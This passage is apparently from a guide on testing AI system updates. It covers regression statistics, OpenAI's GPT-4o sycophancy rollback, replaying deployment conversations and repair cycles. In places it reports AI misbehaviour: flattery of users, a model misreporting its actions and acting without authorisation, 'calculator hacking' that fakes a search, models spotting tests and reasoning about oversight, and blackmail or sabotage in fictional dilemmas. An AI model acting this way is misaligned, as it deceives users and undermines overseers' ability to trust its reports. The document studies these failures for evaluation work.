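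Some of the ten cases may have failed by chance. If 20 of the stored requests pass only half the time, running an unchanged help desk twice will produce about five newly broken cases and five newly fixed ones. The bank should therefore run each broken case several times on both versions. The gain of four points is also uncertain, since a paired test on 14 fixed and 10 broken cases gives a p-value of 0.54.

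An update can also change what the help desk does with a request. It might answer, ask for details, pass the customer to a member of staff or carry out an action. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a statistic for such changes:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request, t and t+1 are consecutive versions of the system, and g gives the type of outcome a version produces. The tester estimates D on stored requests. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, the old version passed 20 fraud reports to staff and the new one answers them itself. If the outcome type is unchanged for the other 980 requests, D is 2%. The change may be an improvement or a serious fault, and the bank needs to read those 20 replies to find out.

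Abbas and colleagues point out that D can't detect a change in the content of an answer if the type of outcome stays the same. If both versions answer all 100 requests in the first example, D is zero, even though 24 results changed between right and wrong. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend using D together with a correctness score. Run-to-run variation can also raise D, so the bank should calculate D between two runs of the old version as well.

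Neither measure accounts for how bad a failure is. Abbas and colleagues handle this by setting a fixed limit for each type of severe failure:

pₖ ≤ εₖ

where pₖ is the probability of failure type k per request and εₖ is the highest probability that the deployer will tolerate. A better average can't compensate for breaking a limit. If one of the ten newly broken replies discloses another customer's account details, the 14 repairs are no argument for releasing the update.

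### Can a tester predict which cases will break?

Checking thousands of replies by hand takes a lot of work, so it helps to know which ones to check. In August 2026 Sheng and Lu tested whether measurements taken while the models run could identify the cases an update had broken. They used five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families of open models, plus the much larger change from Llama 2 to Llama 3. The benchmarks covered multiple-choice questions, maths and programming. The amount of damage varied.

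| Update | Benchmark | Change in accuracy | Old version right | Newly broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 points | 1,245 | 365 (29%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (school maths) | +3.1 points | 1,196 | 31 (3%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH (harder maths) | +1.8 points | 449 | 248 (55%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | HumanEval (programming) | +18.3 points | 67 | 17 (25%) |

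In the first row, the update fixed about 430 of 3,000 answers and broke 365, a net gain of 2.1 points. The models had to answer without working through the questions first, and the old version got only about 42% right. Some of its right answers were probably lucky guesses, which a new version will often lose. A help desk system that usually knows the answer should lose a smaller share of its right answers, as happened on GSM8K.

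Sheng and Lu compared two groups of signals. The first group measures one version's uncertainty. The simplest of these is confidence, the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. The second group compares the two versions. Likelihood drift is the difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same text. A related signal compares the probabilities that they assign to the 50 most likely next tokens at each step, as ranked by the version that wrote the text. Representation drift measures how much the model's internal representations have changed.

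Sheng and Lu scored each signal by how often it ranked a randomly chosen newly broken case as riskier than a randomly chosen case that still worked. Random ranking would score 50%. They used the new version's confidence as the baseline and tested whether adding another signal improved the ranking.

On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone ranked the pair correctly 82–85% of the time, and most other signals added little. On the harder maths benchmark, likelihood drift improved the ranking by 5 to 8 percentage points for three of the five updates within a family and made almost no difference for the other two. On HumanEval, drift improved the ranking for three updates and worsened it for two. Confidence was worse than chance for the Gemma update on HumanEval, at 42%. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

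Sheng and Lu suggest that the form of the answer explains the pattern. A multiple-choice answer is a single choice, so the model's confidence in it contains most of the useful information. One wrong line can make a program fail, even if the model was confident throughout. This explanation is plausible but untested. HumanEval had only 10 to 17 newly broken cases per update, so some of the differences between updates may be due to chance.

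The high scores on MMLU-Pro also depend on knowing that the old answer was right. A tester who knows that doesn't need a signal, because any different answer to a multiple-choice question must be wrong. Without that knowledge, confidence ranked the pair correctly only 59–63% of the time, because the new version may give a low-confidence answer to a question that the old version also got wrong.

Sheng and Lu then tried sending the 10% of requests that looked riskiest back to the old version. The table shows how many of the newly broken cases each signal caught in three of these trials.

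| Update and benchmark | Newly broken | Caught by confidence | Caught by comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 45 | 18 | 12 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, MBPP (programming) | 26 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, HumanEval | 17 | 0 | 5 |

Even the better signal missed at least 60% of the newly broken cases in each trial. Sheng and Lu also chose the comparison signals after seeing the results, which a tester facing a new update couldn't do. Sending requests back to the old version also loses some of the new version's improvements, so only the last trial produced a clear gain in accuracy, of 1.8 points.

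A test of only the cases thought to be at risk would therefore miss much of the damage. Choosing the cases the old version was least confident about doesn't solve this, because its confidence was a poor guide on the programming benchmarks. If the bank already knows the right answers to its stored requests, it should run all of them. If it doesn't, staff can use a signal to help decide which replies to read first, but they should also read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many failures the signal missed. The study's signals require access to a model's internal calculations, which many commercial providers don't give. Sheng and Lu also tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, without a reasoning phase.

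### GPT-4o's sycophancy update

A complete set of stored cases still can't reveal a change in behaviour that none of them tests. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

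OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI trains a model partly by rating its replies and making highly rated replies more likely. The update added ratings from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the influence of the main source of ratings, which had been limiting sycophancy.

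OpenAI also tested the combined update, and the results of its offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, were generally good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Researchers at the company were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but the release process didn't include any of their tests. As with the word limits in Claude Code's prompt, no release test measured the trait that got worse.

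The A/B test was especially likely to mislead because the update had trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also among the results OpenAI used to judge the update. A model that has learned to win users' approval should score well on those ratings.

OpenAI released an update that had good scores even though a few testers had vague doubts about it, and later called this the wrong decision. Blocking every release that makes a tester uneasy would also have drawbacks. But OpenAI could have tested these doubts, for example by writing a few dozen messages in which users describe bad plans and counting how often each version praised the plan.

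By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to the release process, improve its offline and A/B tests, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned to let volunteers try some updates in an "alpha" phase before release. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle changes in future and explain their known limitations.

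OpenAI first reported results from the sycophancy tests in August 2025, for GPT-5. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This time OpenAI checked a random sample of replies for sycophancy, so the A/B tests could detect what the earlier one had missed. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a training signal for GPT-5. If the training and the tests define sycophancy in the same way, the model could score better and still be sycophantic in ways the definition leaves out.

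OpenAI's October 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compared the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model and added new test sets, including one for emotional reliance. Emotional reliance was one of the subjects that OpenAI's researchers were studying in April without a release test.

In its account of the sycophancy update, OpenAI wrote that it used tests of deception more to track progress than to block a release. The clearest sign of a change came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model had regressed on deception. The model had also regressed on asking for authorisation, though it had become less lazy, according to Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes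 continued a task or used outside tools without asking the user. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

### Stored cases before release

A release can go through several stages, starting with a regression set of stored cases that the bank runs after every change. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend running such tests whenever the code, prompt or model version changes, and between releases in case the provider has changed the model. Abbas and colleagues recommend using a fresh set alongside the permanent one to reflect changes in what people ask.

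A regression set detects losses on known tasks only if it includes requests that the current version handles well. For its safety tests, OpenAI uses "Challenging Prompts", a set it built around cases that its existing models handled badly. The set is therefore well suited to checking whether old failures have gone away, but less suited to finding cases that an update has newly broken. OpenAI also warns that error rates on this set don't represent ordinary use.

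### Replaying past conversations

Real conversations can cover situations that nobody thought to store. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI replays them with a new model:

1. Pick a random sample of messages from recent conversations with the current model, after removing details that identify the users.
2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
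3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count the known kinds with another model as the grader.
5. After the release, measure the same behaviours in real use and compare them with the forecasts.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) examines about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models and tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and the two methods could be compared, replaying conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12, while the Challenging Prompts method did so in 7. The typical replay forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if it predicted 10 bad replies per 100,000, the actual rate might be 15.

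For GPT-5.4, however, the replay did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Many of the rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which made that assumption hard to beat. When a rate did change by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay came closer in 8 of 11 cases. Williams and colleagues fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real results, but the forecasts weren't made entirely in advance because they included an improvement to the method that came after the model's release.

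The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the source of these errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from real use had to come from the replay software, not from a change in what people asked. Differences caused by the software accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

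A replay can also find kinds of misbehaviour that testers haven't seen. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before that model's release. However, this is a single example of a fairly common behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 10% chance of including it, so testers still need to search deliberately for rare and dangerous failures.

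Another advantage of replays is that models seldom recognise them as tests. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 read GPT-5.2's conversations and judge whether each was a test. They also measured how often the model's private reasoning discussed how it was being overseen.

| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test | Reasoning about oversight |
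|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Traditional tests, depending on the test | 98.9–100% | 0.8–76% |

Traditional tests seem to be recognisable by their format. The judging model often cited exam-style questions or requests for a file called `solution.py` as signs of a test. A replayed conversation starts with a real user's messages, which usually lack these features. Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour, and a competition maths problem looks like a test whoever sends it. But in tests of misbehaviour, the model's reasoning about being tested or overseen affected its decisions more often than in replays.

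Agents are harder to replay because their replies depend on tools. An unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to prevent, so OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' results. When the imitating model had only basic information, a judging model mistook its imitation for real results 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the imitating model the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to some services. The rate rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell the difference. In this test, which used the work of OpenAI's own staff, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

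The bank could replay its own help desk's conversations in the same way. It would still need a grader for each behaviour it wanted to count. A replay of GPT-4o's conversations would have revealed the sycophancy only if someone had looked for it. A single new reply doesn't show how the customer would respond to it. OpenAI found no clear benefit from simulating several turns in early experiments, but considers this a possible improvement.

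### Testing on live traffic

After the replay, the bank can run a shadow deployment, in which its software sends each live request to both versions but customers receive only the old version's reply. This can reveal slow replies, crashes, unexpected costs and badly formatted output under the current load, and it gives an up-to-date value of D. Both versions receive the same requests, so the bank can also compare them case by case. The new version must not be able to carry out actions, or a customer might get two refunds. Like a replay, a shadow deployment can't show how customers would react to the new replies.

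A limited rollout tests an update on real customers by sending the new version's replies to a small share of them. Some of those customers may be harmed, and the data accumulate slowly. If a bank's help desk handles a million requests a month and the new version gets 1% of them, that is about 330 a day. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 85% to 82% takes roughly 2,400 requests per version, or about a week. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 would appear about once every three days, and the bank might not notice the pattern.

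A slower rollout only helps if the bank measures the right thing. OpenAI's small trial of GPT-4o gave a favourable result, so a longer trial judged by the same ratings might have led to the same decision. The bank should decide beforehand which results will stop the rollout, including any severe failure, and have staff read a random sample of replies as well as the complaints.

The bank must be able to restore the old configuration if the update fails. For this rollback to work, the bank has to keep the old prompt, settings and software, and the provider must still offer the old snapshot. Changing the system prompt is quicker and can reduce the harm in the meantime, as it did with GPT-4o, but OpenAI notes that prompts have a more limited effect on a model's replies than further training does. A rollback also brings back the 14 failures the update had fixed, and it can't undo advice customers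 have already followed or payments an agent has already made. An agent that can issue refunds therefore needs a slower rollout than one that only answers questions.

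## What should happen after a failure is found and repaired?

When the bank's help desk gives a customer bad advice, an employee might edit the system prompt and check that the same question now gets a good answer. But the failure may still come back, and the edit may have broken something else. Meng designed the PSA-Eval framework to track both risks. (PSA stands for "public-space agent", such as the digital front desk in Meng's study.) PSA-Eval uses the failure rather than the score as its basic unit of evaluation, and follows each failure through repair and retesting.

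### A failure as an event

Meng describes a deployed agent as a system whose state changes with each request:

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, xₜ, cₜ)

yₜ = O(sₜ, xₜ, cₜ)

Here sₜ is the system's state at step t, xₜ is the request, and cₜ is the context, which includes the language, model configuration, prompt version and routing. The function T gives the next state, and O gives the reply yₜ. The rule φ equals 1 if the state and reply are unacceptable and 0 otherwise. A run fails if φ(sₜ, yₜ) = 1 at any step.

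Under this definition, a run that contains a mistake is a failure even if it ends well. If the help desk promises a refund it can't give and withdraws the promise three replies later, the run still counts as a failure.

Meng distinguishes three boundaries for the front-desk agent. It crosses the policy boundary if it takes an unsuitable position on a sensitive public issue, the service boundary if it promises something without authority, and the broadcast boundary if its reply is unfit for a lobby's screen and loudspeaker.

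A failure case is the stored record of such an event. It contains the question, the reply, the language, the type of topic, the boundary, the test batch and run, the score, a risk label, the result of human review, and whether the failure has recurred in later tests. Meng also links it to the model configuration, the prompt version and the repair. Each case then goes through four steps:

1. Mark. A reply becomes a candidate if it scores below 20 out of 24, if the automatic judge gives it any risk label other than "excellent", if the scores for the same question in different languages differ by at least 3 points, or if a human reviewer fails it. Candidates that the judge or a reviewer confirms become failure cases.
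2. Patch. Find the smallest part that needs repair, such as one line of the prompt, and link the change to the case.
3. Regress. Rerun the original question, its versions in the other languages, and neighbouring questions on the same topic with the same emotional intensity.
4. Close. Close the case after three consecutive batches without a recurrence, provided that the same source has caused no new failures.

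*ANNEAL* (2026) describes a similar cycle. At the end, the system runs a small trial of the patch, called a canary test, and then keeps the patch or rolls it back.

### The front-desk pilot

In April 2026 Meng tested the financial institution's front desk in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. The questions covered nine types of topic, most of them politically sensitive, at three levels of emotional intensity. Meng asked each of the 27 questions in all three languages, which gave 81 samples. The judge scored each reply from 0 to 3 on eight criteria.

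The average was 23.15 out of 24, and the judge labelled 80 of the 81 replies "excellent". But in 14 groups the scores differed between languages. They differed by at least 3 points in these five groups:

| Topic and intensity | Mandarin | Cantonese | English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 8, charged | 23 | 15 | 24 | 9 |
| Topic 2, charged | 23 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Topic 6, charged | 21 | 24 | 19 | 5 |
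| Topic 6, mild | 24 | 21 | 24 | 3 |
| Topic 1, charged | 20 | 23 | 23 | 3 |

No language was always the worst. Cantonese had the lowest score in the first two groups and the highest in the third.

The average difference over all 27 groups was 1.33 points, so the other nine groups with differing scores differed by only 1 point each. Because Meng ran each question once per language, run-to-run variation could easily explain these 1-point differences. It is less likely to explain a gap of 9 points, but only repeated runs could rule it out.

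Comparing languages also can't reveal a question that is answered equally badly in all of them. In the mild version of topic 2, the Mandarin reply scored 19, and the published figures imply that the other two scored 20. These were among the worst replies in the pilot, yet they differed by only 1 point.

The judge made two kinds of error. Four replies scored below 20, and it labelled three of them "excellent", including the one that scored 15. It also gave every reply the full 3 points for consistency across languages, even in the group with a 9-point gap. The judge received one reply at a time, so it could not compare them. Meng proposes giving it all three replies together, and in any case uses it only to select replies for human review.

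The evidence for PSA-Eval is still thin. The pilot covered one deployed system and used the same model for all three languages, although the full design allows two. The automatic judge produced the scores, and Meng had not yet measured how well it agrees with human reviewers. No failure went through the complete cycle, so it is unknown whether marking, patching and retesting failures this way makes them rarer.

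### Could scores do the same work?

Meng argues that even detailed scores can't replace failures, because a score rates one reply, while a failure is an event that people can trace, repair and test again. Meng accepts that an ordinary test could also report the differences between languages, but says it wouldn't show which prompt version or repair produced a difference, or whether the difference recurs.

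This is a good objection to reporting only an average, but it doesn't apply to a table that lists each score with its question, language group, configuration, date and run. If each run scores 1 when it fails and 0 when it doesn't, the average over many runs is the failure rate for that question and configuration. The repair's effect is the change in that rate. A tester can also score a whole conversation instead of a single reply. Meng's own pilot found candidates by applying thresholds to scores and labels.

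Scores also show how often the system fails, which a collection of failures cannot. Four bad replies out of 81 are a much bigger problem than four out of 10,000, and the bank cannot tell which it has unless it also records successes.

To manage repairs, the bank needs to know who confirmed a failure, what caused it, which repair someone tried and whether the case is still open. Scores don't include this information, and Meng is right to insist on keeping it, but the bank can store it in the same table as the scores. For measuring how the system behaves, scores indexed by configuration and group are at least as useful as PSA-Eval's failure records.

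### How many clean runs should close a case?

Meng suggests requiring at least three passes, as a compromise between cost and confidence. If a fault recurs with probability r in each run, independently of the other runs, it goes undetected in n runs with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. A fault that recurs 30% of the time therefore has a 0.7³, or about 34%, chance of going undetected in three runs.

| Fault recurs in | Passes 3 runs | Passes 10 runs | Passes 59 runs |
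|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of runs | 12.5% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 30% of runs | 34% | 2.8% | almost never |
| 10% of runs | 73% | 35% | 0.2% |
| 5% of runs | 86% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 1% of runs | 97% | 90% | 55% |

With 95% confidence, three clean runs show only that the fault recurs less than 63% of the time. To bring that limit down to 5%, the bank needs enough clean runs that 0.95ⁿ is at most 0.05:

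n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

That means 59 runs without a single recurrence. A limit of 1% takes 299.

The three-pass rule is weaker still if the bank can keep retesting until it gets three passes in a row. With a fault that recurs in 30% of runs, that takes about six runs on average, even if the repair did nothing.

Meng's batches contain several questions, which helps if the fault affects all of them. Three batches in three languages give nine runs, and a fault that occurs in 30% of runs would be missed by all nine only 4% of the time. But a fault that occurs only in Cantonese can appear in only three of those runs. The pilot's question bank also has only one group for each combination of topic and intensity, so it lacks the neighbouring questions that the third step requires.

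The bank should also check how often the old configuration fails, because a failed request may succeed on a second try without any repair. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, allow for this by measuring a repair's net gain:

net gain = Pr[success with the repair] − Pr[success without it]

One study examined repairs that replace a single action in an agent's failed run, using small open models in simulated tasks. Some published methods accept a repair after one to three replays. In the study, repairs chosen this way had a net gain 23 to 58 percentage points lower than repairs chosen by ranking all the candidates on more replays.

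*Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026) counts a question as broken only if the old version answered it correctly in two evaluations and the new version answered it incorrectly in two evaluations and a further replay. This rule removes many false alarms but also misses most intermittent faults. A fault that appears in 30% of runs would show up in both of the new version's evaluations only 9% of the time.

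The number of test runs needed after a repair depends on how much harm a recurrence would do, as does the tolerance for a regression. After a leak of account details, even 299 clean runs would be weak reassurance, and the bank should also block such replies in its software.

### Do repairs cause new failures?

A single added instruction can make an agent fail tasks it used to pass. In *Insights Generator*, Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent improve a spreadsheet agent over several rounds. In one version of the experiment, the coding agent saw only the source code and no record of past failures. After the first round, the spreadsheet agent passed 80% of the tasks held out for testing. The coding agent then added an instruction to write a best estimate when unsure instead of leaving a cell empty. The pass rate fell to 58%, and in 12 of the 13 newly broken tasks, the spreadsheet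 agent had filled in a cell that should have stayed empty.

Repairs based on real failures can also do harm if the only check is whether those failures go away. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that repairs an agent's harness after analysing its failed runs. The original agent scored 53.0% on new tasks in a simulated smartphone. The score rose to 62.0% when the program checked repairs on a second set of tasks and recorded what each one had fixed or broken. Without these precautions, the repaired agent scored 50.6%. Given the variation between runs, this is not a clear loss, but the repairs produced no measurable gain.

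Both versions of the program fixed a similar share of the old failures, but they differed in how much they broke. After one unchecked patch redirected a common messaging tool to a new one, the share of previously passing tasks that failed rose from 8% to 22%. Across the program's patches, changes to prompts and other text fixed about the same share of failures as changes to code, but they broke 17% of working tasks, compared with 8% for code changes.

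A capable model doesn't necessarily write good repairs. In *Harness-R1*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed several models the same ten failures from each of three benchmarks, had each model write a patch for each benchmark, and tested the patches on a total of 1,270 other tasks. Patches by two large models, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, lowered the success rate by an average of 4.3 and 0.4 percentage points respectively. Patches by a much smaller model that the researchers had trained to write repairs raised it by 8.9 points. The training rewarded patches for their effect on a whole batch of tasks, including those the agent had already passed.

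Repairs can generalise well when people have good evidence about what went wrong. Manglik and colleagues gave six software engineers a detailed report on the spreadsheet agent's failures and 90 minutes to improve it. The agent's average score on held-out tasks rose from 27% to 57%. Another six engineers, who had a report from a simpler analysis system, reached 43%. On a harder benchmark of professional tasks, though, eight engineers with the better kind of report raised the score only from 19.4% to 20.5%.

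Retraining a model can hide a failure without removing its cause. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 faced fictional dilemmas and resorted to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in 22% of cases. Training on similar dilemmas, with responses that explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, reduced this to about 3%, and more of the same data reduced it to 1%. But the model did no better on separate audits of its behaviour. Such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect because the test no longer reveals it.

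A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users on their own dilemmas, worked just as well on the test and better on an audit. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for some narrow problems, such as a single trick for getting round a model's safeguards. It is riskier when the recorded failure is a symptom of a broader problem.

### Fresh cases around an old failure

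The bank can make the same mistake with its regression set. If employees keep editing the prompt until every stored case passes, a score of 100% is guaranteed and is weak evidence of how the system will handle the next customer. The repairs may have overfitted, meaning that they suit the stored cases but not the wider problem. The set is still useful for noticing when an old failure returns. To find out whether a repair works more generally, the bank needs to test it on questions that nobody used while writing it.

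In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) study repairs that alter a model's internal calculations to make it refuse a harmful request. For each failure, they test the repaired model on two kinds of new prompts. Some express the same harmful intent in another form, and the model should refuse them too. Others share the original request's wording or structure but are harmless, and the model should still answer them. The two kinds need separate scores, because a model that refused everything would do perfectly on the first and fail completely on the second. Some repairs hardly changed the model's MMLU score but made it refuse many of the harmless prompts.

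Suppose the bank repairs its failures on disputed payments by telling the help desk to ask when an unrecognised payment took place. It could test the repair on new variants of the failure, such as an unknown direct debit, a customer writing in Spanish, or a dispute that comes up halfway through a conversation about something else. It could also test similar cases where the question isn't needed, such as a customer who asks when a salary payment will arrive, or one who has already given the date of the disputed payment. If the help desk asks these customers for a date too, the repair is too broad.

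Test cases written after a repair should vary more than the wording of the original failure. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) warns that a model asked to write new cases from a single failure tends to produce near-copies, which add little evidence. It recommends describing the mechanism behind the failure first. In one example, an agent accepted only two of ten payment requests because it had worked from an incomplete list. A tester who knows this can vary the length of the list, the app and the task, and check whether the agent reads the whole list each time.

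Fresh cases also make better use of the 59 runs. Running one sentence 59 times tests only that sentence. If the bank runs 59 different variants once each and all pass, it can be 95% confident that the average failure rate for such requests is below 5%, provided the variants are a fair sample of what customers ask. Once employees use a failed variant to improve the repair, it belongs in the regression set, and the next test needs new variants.

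### Keeping and revising the repair history

Every repair becomes part of the configuration that later tests measure. If the bank changes the model and adds five lines to the prompt between two tests, it can't tell from the scores alone which change helped. A dated history of repairs lets the bank rebuild earlier configurations or remove one repair at a time, as Anthropic did with the lines of Claude Code's system prompt.

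The history should record repairs to the judge separately from repairs to the system. Meng counts recalibrating the judge's prompt as a possible patch. This can be correct if the judge failed a good reply, but it can also close a case without changing what the customer receives. The bank should then rescore its stored replies, as it should after any edit to a judge's prompt.

It also matters which model the bank used to test a repair. When Liao and Liang chose repairs for the 7B model by having the larger Qwen2.5-14B replay household tasks, the 7B model's success rate was 25 percentage points lower than with repairs chosen from its own replays. Using retrained versions of the 7B model to choose repairs for the original led to even larger losses, of 55 to 60 points. The retrained versions performed about equally well across repairs that made a large difference to the original. When the original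 chose repairs for the retrained versions, the loss was only 2 to 5 points, partly because they had less to gain from any repair. These are small models in a simulated house, but the bank should still test each repair on the configuration that will use it.

Some repairs stop being necessary. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) logged 118 failures by AI agents in a personal collection of documents and scripts, mostly over six weeks. After a fix, the same kind of failure recurred in 39 cases and did not recur for at least a week in 8. The outcome of the other 71 was unknown. Out-of-date documentation was the most common problem, and it kept returning in new forms as the files changed.

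Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then replayed five old failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the fix and three times without. The agent finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure didn't occur even without the fix. In the fourth, the failure returned when the automatic check was missing, and the check stopped it every time. An occasional failure can easily not show up in three runs, so the other fixes may still help.

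Old rules tend to accumulate. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a study of 1,867 software projects where instruction files for AI agents grew by 226% on average over their lifetime, and older instructions were less likely to be deleted. After a model update, the bank can remove its old repairs one at a time, each time running the related failure cases and some new, similar cases without the repair. It should restore the repair if the failure returns. After enough runs without the failure, it can delete the line from the prompt, but for a severe failure it should keep any check that its software enforces.

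## Can outsiders check that the system in use is the one that was tested?

Suppose a regulator has a provider's safety report on a model and wants to know whether it applies to a bank's help desk that uses the model. The regulator can't inspect the provider's servers, so it depends on what the provider discloses. The report would have to name the exact snapshot tested. The API would have to return the identity of whatever answered each request, including any fallback, which Anthropic already discloses to users of Fable 5. The provider would also have to publish a dated record of changes to its prompts, filters and routing, and the bank would need a similar record for its part of the system.

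### What providers make public

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked for these links in public documents, terms of service and ordinary API responses. They gave nine companies that sell access to their own models a score out of 37. The average was 16.4 (44%), and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

| What the provider offers | Providers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a version or date | 9 |
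| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documented identifiers that fix one snapshot | 5 |
| A list showing which snapshot each alias refers to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the tested snapshot | 1, in part |
| A way to connect an API response to a safety evaluation | 0 |

Most of these providers publish substantial test results, but outsiders can't match them to the system in use. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports safety scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. Developers request dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but the card doesn't state which snapshot produced the scores.

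Anthropic came closest to showing that the system in use is the one that was tested. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, though some results on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Customers still have to trust the model name that the API returns, because the provider sets it and nobody outside can check it.

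Providers disclose less about their chat apps than about their APIs. None of the seven providers that offer both said which dated snapshot the app was using.

Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosting services. Only Together AI published the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Replicate identifies each deployed version by a content hash, a short code calculated from the files, so it couldn't replace the files without changing the hash. An evaluator can record the hash and request the same version later, but still relies on Replicate to run that version.

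One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score, but did not score the providers again. The paper inconsistently gives both three and four as the number of providers that document changes in the behaviour of existing versions, and it wrongly uses `claude-sonnet-4-6`, a fixed snapshot, as an example of an alias. The zero in the last row is more reliable than the totals, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. It means they found no public way to make the connection, but the providers may well have internal records that would allow it.

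*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, examines the public documents of seven developers and six hosts and finds no provider that connects its evaluations to the system it serves. The researchers also ran four small probes of live systems. The first looked at replies that steer the user away from an unsafe request without refusing it. The second compared DeepSeek V3 across hosts, and the third compared languages within a single deployment. The fourth repeated the same queries for 30 days, with settings intended to remove randomness.

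Behaviour varied in these probes, but the researchers couldn't identify the causes. If a reply changes on day 20, an outsider would need to know what the provider was running on days 19 and 20 to explain why.

A test posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2026, *the name is not the model*, found a much larger difference. Its author sent 100 harmful requests to `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` through OpenRouter and directly through Google. A panel of eleven AI graders found that the model complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. The author then compared two routes within OpenRouter that returned the same dated version name. One complied with 25 requests that the other refused, and the reverse never happened.

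A split of 25 to 0 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The weights might still have been identical, since a hidden system prompt on one route could have the same effect. The test shows that an identical version name is weak evidence of identical behaviour, but it covered only one model and one forwarding service, so it can't show how common such differences are.

### Comparing two sets of replies

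An outsider can also look for changes in the replies themselves. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution. One set comes from the API, and the other might come from an open model's published weights, run independently by the tester. Nobody outside the company has the weights of a closed model such as Claude, so the tester can only compare the API's current replies with its earlier ones or with replies from another way of accessing the model.

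The test works as follows:

1. Collect about ten replies to each of 25 prompts from both sources, at the same temperature.
2. Take pairs of replies to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token.
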